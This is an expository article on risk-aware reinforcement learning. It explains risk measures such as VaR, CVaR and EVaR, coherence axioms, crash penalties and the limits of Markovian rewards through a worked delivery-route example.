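# Risk-aware reinforcement learning: using probability distributions over outcomes to make safer decisions

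## From expected reward to a distribution of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it moves towards the behaviour with the highest average total score. Behaviour with an excellent average can still occasionally end in disaster, because many small gains can outweigh one rare and very large loss. Risk-aware reinforcement learning is a family of methods that model the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and choose actions based on the severity of bad outcomes or the probability of harm.

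### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s, such as the position of a vehicle and the condition of the road, and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R, which may be negative. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If earlier events matter, for example because past trips have worn down the tyres, the modeller has to include tyre wear in the state. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The most general policies use the whole history of the run so far, while simpler ones use only the current state.

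Rewards arrive one at a time, and the return G adds them up over a run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, their discounted sum stays finite even when a run never ends. Because the environment involves chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The return is therefore random, and each policy has a return distribution, which gives the returns it can produce and their probabilities.

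Comparing policies requires turning each distribution into a single number. The standard choice is the mean, so the agent looks for the policy π that maximises E[G], the expected return. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, presented this choice as the convention it is. Once chance enters, he wrote, it is "in general meaningless" to speak of maximising the return, and so "we must agree" to value a policy by some average of its results. In 1957 he called the idea "fairly unanimously accepted", in a passage that Bellemare (2023) asks students to question in a university lecture, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The convention is usually called risk-neutral. It ignores the variance and every other feature of the distribution beyond the mean (García and Fernández, 2015, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

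### Two routes

A small example makes the consequence concrete. A delivery vehicle can reach its customer by a short route or by a detour. The short route returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −90 with probability 0.02, the second case being a crash. The detour always returns 7. The mean of the short route is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 9.8 − 1.8 = 8,

so the risk-neutral agent takes the short route, and takes it every time.

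Suppose the vehicle takes the short route on 50 independent trips and is repaired after any crash. The probability of no crash is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the probability of at least one crash is about 0.64. The expected total reward is 400, compared with 350 for the detour. The actual total is 400 with one crash and 300 with two. Two or more crashes happen with probability about 0.26, so the short route earns more total reward than the detour in roughly three cases out of four.

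This defence of the mean is fair when losses can average out. If −90 captures all the harm of a crash and the operator runs thousands of trips, the average per trip will settle near 8 and the operator will come out ahead. The defence fails when a loss cannot average out, because someone has died or the firm has gone bankrupt. Bellman's own paper contains a problem of this sort. A machine can work either of two gold mines, and each use may damage it beyond repair. The optimal rule compares, for each mine, the immediate expected gain with the immediate expected loss. It counts ruin only as the gold that the machine will no longer dig. The objective leaves out any other harm from the machine's destruction unless somebody writes it into the reward.

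People often don't choose by expected value alone. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, offer a choice between 50 for certain and a 5 per cent chance of 1000. Both have a mean of 50, and most people take the certain amount. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, describe a case closer to the delivery vehicle, in which an autonomous car shortens its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision. They call such a policy optimal in expectation "yet operationally unacceptable".

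### Why the average is so convenient

If the mean has such an obvious blind spot, its long reign needs explaining. Much of the explanation is mathematical. Write Vπ(s) for the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π, where π uses only the current state. Then

Vπ(s) = E[R + γVπ(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. This is the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. The equation holds because an average of averages is itself an average, provided each one counts in proportion to its probability. Mathematicians call this the tower property and write it E[G] = E[E[G | S′]].

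Suppose that all crashes on the short route happen on icy days, that one day in ten is icy, and that a fifth of icy trips end in a crash. The overall crash probability is still 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The short route has a mean return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10 on icy days and always returns 10 on dry days. Weighting these means by how often each kind of day occurs gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, the same overall mean as before. The overall mean therefore depends only on the mean for each kind of day and how often that kind occurs.

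Now let the vehicle observe the road before it chooses. On a dry day 10 beats 7, so it takes the short route; on an icy day 7 beats −10, so it takes the detour. Each decision needs only the figures for its own state, and the two separate best choices together make the best overall policy, with a mean of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7. Bellman called the general rule the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and the first decision, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. If V(s) now stands for the best achievable expected return from s, the rule becomes

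V(s) = max over actions a of E[R + γV(S′) | s, a].

This recursion splits a thousand-step problem into a thousand one-step problems. Muni and colleagues describe it as the algorithmic basis of dynamic programming, which solves such equations exactly when the probabilities are known, and of modern deep reinforcement learning.

The same structure explains why the agent can ignore its past. Rewards already collected add the same amount to every option still open, so they cannot change which option has the highest mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state a theorem that, under technical conditions on the states, actions and rewards, the equation has a unique solution and a single fixed rule from current states to actions achieves it. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) note that a policy with access to the full history can do no better, but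 they warn that the optimal policy may still produce catastrophic runs.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat the expected return as one special case among many possible objectives, and note that many of the others have no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. An agent that must keep its total reward above some floor, for instance, has reason to act differently when it is well above the floor than when one more loss would take it below, even if its current state is the same.

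### What "safe" can mean

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning broadly, as learning in problems where it is important to perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints during training, deployment or both. A method can meet one of these demands while failing another.

A safe agent may need to consider the bad end, or tail, of the return distribution. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent chooses the first because its expected return is higher by 1. But in the worst case the first policy returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second returns 310 + 2γ, so an agent that cares about the tail chooses the second. Measures such as conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, define this kind of preference precisely.

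Safety can also mean a low probability of a specific event: a crash, a bankruptcy, a dose above the toxic limit. In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki scored policies partly by the probability that a run ends in an error state. For the short route, that probability is 0.02 per trip, and it stays at 0.02 if the designer changes the crash penalty from 90 to 40, although the tail of the return changes. Conversely, a day lost to a road closure might give a return of −90 without harming anyone. Whether it is better to limit the tail of the return or the probability of the event depends largely on whether the reward penalizes harm correctly, and designers often have poor grounds for thinking that it does.

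Accidents during training are a separate problem. Common exploration methods pick some actions at random and are, according to García and Fernández, blind to the risk of those actions. An agent without outside knowledge has to enter a harmful state before it can learn that the state is harmful. If it tries the short route a thousand times before settling on the detour, it ends up with a safe policy but crashes about 20 times in the process. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but they may be the whole problem for a physical helicopter, one of the survey's recurring cases. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by García and Fernández, proposes starting from a mediocre but robust behaviour and improving it cautiously. Its test tasks include helicopter hovering and automatic parking.

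### From exponential utility to whole distributions

Attempts to go beyond the mean are almost as old as the theory. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Howard and Matheson (1972) with the first work in the field and with the term "risk-sensitive". Their paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaces the expected return with a certain equivalent, the sure amount a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble. They computed it with an exponential utility function, in which a single constant sets the degree of risk aversion. For weak aversion, the result is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Howard and Matheson showed how to optimise it by methods much like those for the ordinary problem, which explains much of its lasting popularity. A few years later, *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* showed that when exponential utility is combined with time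 preference, the best policy may have to change over time, even when the state does not.

For decades, most of this work assumed that the decision maker already knew the probabilities. In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández blamed its slow uptake in reinforcement learning on those time-dependent policies and on a lack of algorithms that could learn directly from experience, with Borkar's work in 2001 and 2002 as the main exception. They divided the literature into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They also covered a 2010 proposal by Morimura and colleagues to estimate the probability density of the return itself, which could then be used to calculate any measure of risk. They were unenthusiastic, noting that one of the resulting algorithms had worked only on a very simple problem with 14 states.

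Two years later, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) applied the idea at a far larger scale in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. They removed the expectations from the Bellman equation so that it related entire distributions. In their version, the random return from a state and action has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted random return from the next state and action. They acknowledged roots in operations research going back to 1973, but argued that earlier work had used the distribution only for special purposes and that it deserved a central role. Their agent learned approximate return distributions for Atari 2600 video games and set new records on a number of them. It used the distributions to improve learning, but still chose the action with the highest mean return, so it was not a cautious agent.

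Others have since used learned distributions in healthcare, navigation and algorithm discovery, according to *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024), and a textbook on the subject came out in 2023. The older concern with risk has also returned. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on managing financial positions, combines learning methods from distributional reinforcement learning with an objective from the literature on risk measures.

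That pairing joins two separate questions, and a third applies to both. The first is which number, computed from a return distribution, to use for ranking actions. The second is how to learn the distribution when the agent sees only one return per run and the outcomes of most interest are the rarest. The third is how far to trust the result. Bellemare and colleagues state that their distribution describes chance in the environment and leaves out the agent's uncertainty about that environment. The two-route example assumes that the crash probability of 0.02 is correct. A real operator would have only a log of past trips, and after 50 trips on the short route there is a 36 per cent chance that the log contains no crash. Every logged trip would then have returned 10, and any sensible measure of risk computed from the log, however cautious, would rank the short route above the detour.

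## Measures of risk and what each one ignores

A risk measure turns a return distribution into one number, and the agent picks the policy with the highest number. Two such measures are the mean and the worst possible return. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) place these at opposite ends of a scale in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* and think most robots need something in between. The mean can hide a car's rare crashes by averaging them with many safe trips. Judging the car only by its worst possible return would keep it parked, because any trip could end in a crash. Every measure in between discards part of the distribution, which causes its failures.

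Suppose for now that the probabilities in the two-route example are correct. The detour always returns 7, so any reasonable measure scores it at 7. The short route returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −90 with probability 0.02, and its score varies enormously from one measure to the next. (Texts on finance often score losses instead of returns, so that a low number is good, and many of them write 95 per cent for the level that others write as 5 per cent.)

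### Variance

The simplest correction to the mean subtracts a penalty for spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for the short route is

0.98 × (10 − 8)² + 0.02 × (−90 − 8)² = 3.92 + 192.08 = 196.

The short route's return has a variance of 196 and a standard deviation of 14. A mean-variance agent scores a policy by E[G] − c·Var(G), where the constant c sets the size of the penalty for variance. The short route scores 8 − 196c, so the detour scores higher when c exceeds 1/196, or about 0.005.

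The penalty treats unusually high and unusually low returns alike. Suppose a third route returns 6 with probability 0.98 and 106 with probability 0.02. This windfall route never crashes, but its returns are those of the short route reflected about 8, so it has the same mean, 8, and the same variance, 196. The two routes therefore get equal scores for every value of c, and they would also get equal scores if the penalty were on the standard deviation. A penalty that counts only shortfalls below the mean distinguishes them, and *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) shows that a family of such measures is mathematically well behaved. One member of the family, which subtracts the root-mean-square shortfall from the mean, gives the short route a score of −5.9 and the windfall route a score of 6.0.

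### Entropic risk

Entropic risk uses an exponential function to give bad returns more influence:

ERM_β(G) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)],

where log is the natural logarithm and β > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. As β shrinks towards 0 the score approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst possible return. This is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson derived from exponential utility, so it belongs equally to expected utility theory, the main rival to risk measures.

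With β = 0.01, the short route scores 6.62, less than the detour. The detour scores higher once β exceeds about 0.0078. With β = 0.1, the short route's score falls to −50.9, because the average multiplies the probability of a crash by e⁹, about 8,100, and the probability of an ordinary trip by about 0.37.

The approximation for weak aversion, the mean minus β/2 times the variance, can lead to the wrong choice. At β = 0.01 it gives the short route a score of 8 − 0.98 = 7.02, which is high enough for the vehicle to take it, while the exact score favors the detour. The approximation ignores how lopsided the distribution is, and distributions with rare disasters are typically lopsided.

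### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for rewards as

VaR_α(G) = the largest z for which P(G < z) ≤ α.

At α = 0.05, the short route has a VaR of 10 because the probability of a return below 10 is 0.02, within the permitted 0.05. An agent that maximises VaR at this level takes the short route, even if the crash penalty is nine million instead of 90. Rockafellar criticises any rule that fixes only the probability of compliance, because it doesn't distinguish violations that are inconvenient from those that are disastrous.

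At α = 0.01, the same route has a VaR of −90. The score drops abruptly by 100 when α falls below 0.02, so whoever sets α needs to know roughly how likely the disaster is for VaR to reflect it. Majumdar and Pavone consider a related practice, capping the probability of a bad event, suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but they reject it where the size of the damage varies.

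### Conditional value at risk, in three forms

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the whole tail instead of reading off its boundary:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u(G) over u from 0 to α.

At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes on the short route consists of the 2 per cent of trips that crash and another 8 per cent that do not. Their average is

(0.02 × (−90) + 0.08 × 10) / 0.1 = −10.

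For any α of at least 0.02, the same sum gives 10 − 2/α. This equals 7 when α = 2/3, so the agent takes the detour when α is below 2/3 and the short route when α is above it. At α = 1, the score is the ordinary mean, 8.

The tail has to contain exactly a fraction α of the probability, even if that means counting only part of a single outcome's probability. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simpler formula, the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR. The two agree for continuous distributions. But on the short route at α = 0.1, the VaR is 10 and every possible return is at or below 10, so the simpler formula gives the ordinary mean, 8, which hides the crash. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the exact version for distributions where single outcomes have positive probability in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The difference matters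 in practice because any finite set of simulated or recorded runs is a distribution of this kind.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had already found a second form, which replaces the tail with a search over a threshold z:

CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(0, z − G)] }.

CVaR is the maximum, over all thresholds z, of z minus 1/α times the average amount by which returns fall short of z. For the short route at α = 0.1, a threshold of 7 gives 7 − 10 × 0.02 × 97 = −12.4, and a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 10 × 0.02 × 100 = −10. At a threshold of 20, even ordinary trips fall short, and the result is −100. The maximum is at z = 10, so the same calculation gives a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of −10.

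This form makes computation easier because, for a fixed z, the expression is an ordinary expectation, and methods built for expectations can handle it. With finitely many scenarios and rewards that depend linearly on the decision, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve at large scale. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to train predictive models, where fixing the threshold splits the problem into a separate one for each case.

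The third form drops the tail altogether and imagines an adversary who may distort the probabilities:

CVaR_α(G) = min over q of Σ qᵢgᵢ, where each qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and the qᵢ sum to 1.

Here the gᵢ are the possible returns, the pᵢ their true probabilities and the qᵢ the distorted ones. At α = 0.1 the adversary can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 10. It raises the probability of a crash from 0.02 to 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for ordinary trips, and the mean becomes 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × 10 = −10. At α = 2/3 the largest multiplier is 1.5, so the probability of a crash rises only to 0.03 and the mean is 7, equal to the value of the detour.

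CVaR also tests robustness to errors in the model's probabilities. A policy that scores well at α = 0.1 would still perform well if its worst outcomes were ten times as likely as the model predicts. This guarantee doesn't cover outcomes missing from the model, because ten times a probability of zero is still zero.

### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) began as a bound. Chernoff's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a very low return by means of the exponential average that appears in entropic risk: for any β > 0,

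P(G ≤ z) ≤ E[exp(−βG)] · exp(βz).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a return that the agent will fall to or below with probability at most α. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) follows this derivation, which ends by choosing the β that gives the highest such return:

EVaR_α(G) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(G) + (log α)/β }.

The result never exceeds CVaR, which never exceeds VaR. The paper uses this ordering to search for policies with a good VaR or CVaR. It solves the entropic problem for a range of values of β and keeps the policy with the best result, which is a guaranteed lower bound on that policy's VaR or CVaR.

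EVaR also has an adversary that distorts the probabilities, and Hau and colleagues give its constraint as KL(q‖p) ≤ log(1/α). Here KL is the relative entropy, the average of log(qᵢ/pᵢ) under the distorted probabilities q. CVaR caps every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ at 1/α, while EVaR caps only the average logarithm of the ratios, so EVaR permits every distortion that CVaR permits and more. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the crash probability from 0.02 to about 0.735, and the short route scores −63.5.

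For the short route, the three measures give these scores:

| Risk level α | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −30 | −76.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −10 | −63.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | −23.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.8 | −1.2 |

The same α can mean very different degrees of caution depending on the risk measure. The detour ranks better under VaR only when α is below 0.02, under CVaR when it is below 2/3, and under EVaR when it is below about 0.998.

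The choice of measure would hardly matter if returns were normally distributed. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) shows that VaR, CVaR and EVaR would then all equal the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. At α = 0.05 the multiples are about 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45. A normal distribution with the short route's mean of 8 and standard deviation of 14 would therefore have scores of −15, −21 and −26. Compared with the short route's true scores, this VaR is far too low, and the CVaR and EVaR are far too high.

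### The coherence axioms

Deciding between measures by trying them on examples could go on for ever. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, instead proposed four properties that any measure of financial risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For a measure ρ of returns G and H, they are:

- Monotonicity: if G is at least as high as H in every circumstance, then ρ(G) ≥ ρ(H). The agent may not mark a policy down for doing better.
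- Translation invariance: ρ(G + m) = ρ(G) + m for any certain amount m. A sure payment raises the score by its own size, so reward already banked cannot change the ranking of the options that remain.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kG) = kρ(G) for any k ≥ 0. Doubling every stake doubles every score and leaves the agent's choices as they were.
- Superadditivity: ρ(G + H) ≥ ρ(G) + ρ(H). Two ventures together score at least as well as the sum of their separate scores, since a good result in one may offset a bad result in the other. Written for losses, the inequality turns round and the property becomes subadditivity.

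Majumdar and Pavone apply the axioms to robots by imagining a certification agency that demands a deposit to cover the damage a robot may do. A robot that causes less damage than another under all conditions should not need a larger deposit, and a known extra charge should raise the deposit by exactly that amount. The argument assumes that costs are in money. Rewards in reinforcement learning are often arbitrary scores, and this weakens the case for homogeneity in particular.

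CVaR and EVaR are coherent. The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation fails monotonicity, VaR fails superadditivity, and entropic risk fails homogeneity. According to Rockafellar, nobody had identified a coherent measure of much practical use when the coherence axioms appeared, and CVaR filled that gap. Majumdar and Pavone recount that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

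The axioms also explain why CVaR and EVaR can both be described in terms of an adversary. Rockafellar presents a general theorem that, apart from a technical condition, a measure is coherent exactly when its score is the worst mean over some set of probability distributions. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing the set of distributions to guard against.

Coherence guarantees less than the name suggests. The mean and the worst case are both coherent. Rockafellar points out that even a rule based only on one arbitrary scenario satisfies every axiom. An agent could compare the two routes by what would happen on one particular dry Tuesday, and its risk measure would still be coherent. Majumdar and Pavone exclude such rules by adding law invariance, which requires equal scores for equal distributions. They also require that two returns that always rise and fall together get no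 credit for diversification.

### Two vehicles or one

VaR's failure of superadditivity can change what an agent does. Suppose the operator has two loads to deliver by the short route, and α = 0.03. Each trip has a crash probability of 0.02, which is below α, so each has a VaR of 10. If two vehicles travel independently, their total return is 20 with probability 0.9604, −80 with probability 0.0392 and −180 with probability 0.0004. The chance of at least one crash is 0.0396, which exceeds α, so the VaR of the total is −80, although the separate VaRs add up to 20.

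If both loads go in one vehicle, all returns double. The total is then 20 with probability 0.98 and −180 with probability 0.02, and the VaR is 20. An agent that maximises VaR will put both loads in one vehicle. CVaR at the same level is −81.3 for two vehicles and −113.3 for one, so an agent that maximises CVaR will split the loads.

The VaR agent is right to prefer one vehicle if the operator loses its licence at the first crash, whatever the size of the load. The chance of ruin is then 0.02 with one vehicle and 0.0396 with two. Diversification makes an extreme total loss less likely but increases the chance of some loss. Which effect matters more depends on whether harm adds up across crashes or a single crash is enough to cause ruin.

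*Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, by the insurance researchers Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, raises a related objection about the capital that regulators make companies hold against losses. Subadditivity lets two companies hold less capital after a merger than they held separately, and the reduction can be large enough to raise the risk that losses exceed the capital. The paper adds a condition to prevent this and finds that VaR satisfies it at the lowest cost by the paper's criterion. The argument concerns losses that fall on outsiders once the capital has run out. Outsiders can also bear losses when a company deploys a machine and people are in its path.

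### What happens to a windfall

Suppose some safe trips on the short route earn a bonus of 1000, so the return is 1010 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.97 and −90 with probability 0.02. The bonus never lowers the return, and it raises the mean from 8 to 18.

With c = 0.02, the bonus lowers a mean-variance agent's score from 4.08 to −184.7. The agent would give up reward to have the bonus removed, which violates monotonicity. With entropic risk at β = 0.01, the bonus raises the score from 6.62 to 7.59, enough to beat the detour.

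CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at −10 because the bonus lies outside the worst tenth of outcomes. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti give a similar example with normally distributed losses, in which improving every outcome outside the tail, by any amount, leaves VaR and CVaR unchanged. They propose EVaR as a remedy because it takes the whole distribution into account. With the bonus, EVaR at α = 0.1 rises by less than 0.1, even though the mean more than doubles.

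EVaR can even give no credit for an improvement. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes EVaR as strictly monotone, meaning any improvement with positive probability raises the score. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prove this only for distributions whose worst outcome has probability below α. On the short route at α = 0.01, for example, EVaR is −90 with or without the bonus.

A mixture solves the problem more directly. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1 scores the original short route at −1 and the improved one at 4. Rockafellar shows that such mixtures are coherent and that the threshold form still applies to them. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti object that such measures may be hard to interpret and to optimise at scale. The concern about optimisation seems misplaced for this mixture, because it adds only an ordinary expectation to the CVaR problem.

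Ignoring everything outside the tail can also distort predictions. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, a model predicts the probabilities of two classes whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the class that occurs, and only losses above a threshold of 0.5 count. Once the model gives the common class a probability of about 0.61, its loss on that class falls to the threshold, and raising that probability further brings no benefit. The best prediction under this measure is therefore about 0.61 and 0.39, which nearly doubles the probability of the rarer class. These probabilities may be a sensible basis for a cautious decision, but they are misleading as a forecast.

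### Units and stakes

Under entropic risk, unlike CVaR and EVaR, multiplying every reward by the same positive number can reverse the agent's preference. With β = 0.005, the short route scores 7.42 and beats the detour. If every reward is multiplied by ten and β stays the same, the short route scores about −175 and loses to the detour, which scores 70.

If only the units have changed, say from euros to ten-cent coins, the reversal is an error, and dividing β by ten corrects it. A designer can easily make this error by rescaling rewards to help training without adjusting β. If the actual stakes have grown tenfold, the reversal may be good judgement, because a firm that can absorb a loss of 90 might not survive one of 900. Positive homogeneity rules out this kind of caution. Rockafellar notes that the axiom has been questioned on several grounds, and his broader definition of coherence omits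 it and admits entropic risk. *RASR* (2022) identifies a compensating advantage of entropic risk when decisions are made over many steps, because it ranks choices consistently over time, whereas CVaR and EVaR do not.

### Who sets the risk level

The mathematics does not determine α. One consideration in choosing it is whether the decision will be repeated. Repetition favours using the average if losses can average out, but Ruszczyński and Shapiro, who work on optimisation under uncertainty, warn that the first few results may still be very bad.

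When trips are repeated, the meaning of α also depends on what counts as one run. At α = 0.1, the short route scores −10 for a single trip. For the total of 50 independent trips, it scores about 200, or 4 per trip, which is still below the detour's 7. For the total of a thousand trips, it scores about 7.2 per trip, which is above the detour's score. An operator that applies α to yearly totals can therefore send its vehicles down the more dangerous road while appearing as cautious as one that applies it to each trip.

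The reweighting form gives a firmer basis for choosing α. The short route has the higher mean as long as its crash probability stays below 0.03, which is 1.5 times the estimate of 0.02. Engineers can use accident records and tests to judge whether their estimate might be off by that much, which is far easier than deciding how much to care about the worst tenth of outcomes. But this reading uses one number for both dislike of chance and distrust of the model. Löhr and colleagues use a second setting for the distrust. The amount of data also limits how small α can usefully be. With 100 recorded runs and α = 0.01, the tail consists of a single run.

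The level α expresses an attitude to harm, and there is a good reason not to let the operator choose it. The operator collects the average over thousands of trips, so it has an interest in setting α close to 1, but a pedestrian cannot offset an injury against thousands of safe trips. A public body could set both the level and the period to which it applies before anyone knows which route those choices will favour. Majumdar and Pavone expect that regulators may one day prescribe approved risk measures for autonomous cars and drones, as they already do for banks.

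## Can a different reward or a constraint do the same job?

Setting α is awkward, so a designer might want to avoid it. If a reward of −90 is too mild a penalty for a crash, the designer can lower the reward and let the agent keep maximising its average return. Alternatively, the designer can keep the reward and add a separate limit on harm. Both methods are simpler than learning a whole return distribution, and for some problems they are enough.

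### The case for leaving caution to the reward

According to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what this takes for granted. They start from preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete histories of what the agent observes and does. The argument needs those preferences to meet four conditions:

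- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when a coin, fair or weighted, decides whether the agent gets that lottery or some third lottery C. A and C never happen together, so C should not affect the choice.
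- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences with these four properties always rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. A designer can turn u into a reward by giving the agent the change in u at each step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, so an agent that maximises expected total reward also maximises expected utility. The shape of u then determines how cautious the agent is, and a separate risk measure looks either redundant or irrational.

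The argument works for the two routes. If a crash has value v, the short route has a mean of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02v, which is less than the detour's 7 only when v is below −140. Changing the value of a crash from −90 to −150 therefore makes an ordinary risk-neutral agent take the detour.

### How large the penalty has to be

The figure of −140 depends on the crash probability, p. The tipping point is 10 − 3/p, which is −20 for p = 0.1 and −2,990 for p = 0.001. A designer who wants the vehicle to take the detour in every case must therefore know p, or at least a lower limit on it, before choosing the reward.

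The same crash penalty can be right for every road, even where it favors the short route over the detour, but only if its size can be defended in units of delivery reward. If a crash really is as bad as −140, the vehicle should take the short route whenever crashes are rarer than one in 50. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Knox and others of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Under even the most cautious of these functions, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

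Some designers want the agent to make harm as unlikely as possible, regardless of the task reward. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for the smallest penalty that achieves this. In its introductory example, the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the run ends, and an unsafe state is closer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the losses sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 before the agent prefers the goal, and it has to be larger still if the agent's moves sometimes fail.

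Their general formula for the reward at an unsafe state is

(smallest reward − largest reward) × diameter / controllability.

The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and policies. The controllability is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of ending safely. On the two routes, the rewards apart from the crash range from 7 to 10, the diameter is one step and the controllability is 0.02, so the formula gives −150. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the formula as an exact threshold, but here a reward of −145 for crashing would be enough.

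Computing either quantity exactly requires knowing every policy, so their agent estimates the penalty during training from the gap between its lowest and highest value estimates. They also tested fixed penalties between 0 and −5 in a small grid world with lava, where random moves replace a quarter of the agent's moves. Larger penalties lengthened training, so a designer who chooses an enormous penalty to be safe makes learning slower.

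Delay raises the price further. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* treats actions with certain results, where the paper (2022) traps the agent in an unsafe state and charges it a fixed amount K at every later step. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to disaster within H steps. Comparing the best possible run after an unsafe action with the worst possible safe run gives the condition

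K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, K must exceed about 0.7 if disaster follows within five steps, and 193 if it can take fifty.

### Why caution about the total does not split into steps

A penalty can discourage a specific event, but caution about the total return is harder to put into a reward. Suppose an operator values a total return of G at √G, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. A delivery that adds 9 to the return raises this utility by 3 if the total was zero, but by only 1 if the total was already 16, because √25 − √16 = 1. The same delivery should therefore be rewarded with 3 in one run and 1 in the other. An ordinary reward function cannot make that distinction because it is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

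The von Neumann–Morgenstern argument is simple because it lets the reward depend on the entire history. To obtain a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues have to add a fifth condition. Putting the same first step in front of two histories may change the preference between them only by scaling its strength, by a factor that depends only on that step.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider two Markovian reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, where γ is at least 0.5. They prove that if both reward functions rank all infinite runs in the same order, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. A designer who wants to make the agent cautious therefore cannot find a second reward whose return is a curved, increasing function of the first one's return. This rules out the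 standard cautious utilities: exponential, logarithmic, quadratic and power functions.

The proof represents each run by a list of weights, one for each state–action pair. A pair's weight is the sum of γ^t over all steps t at which the run uses that pair. The weights always sum to 1/(1 − γ), and the return is the sum of each pair's weight times its reward, so it is a linear function of the weights. In a run that uses only two pairs, each step adds γ^t to one of the two weights. When γ is at least 0.5, a suitable sequence of choices can divide the total between them in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. The possible weights for any two pairs therefore form a line segment. If two rewards rank all runs alike, the same points on every such segment must be equally good under both, and this forces the two linear functions to agree up to scale and a constant.

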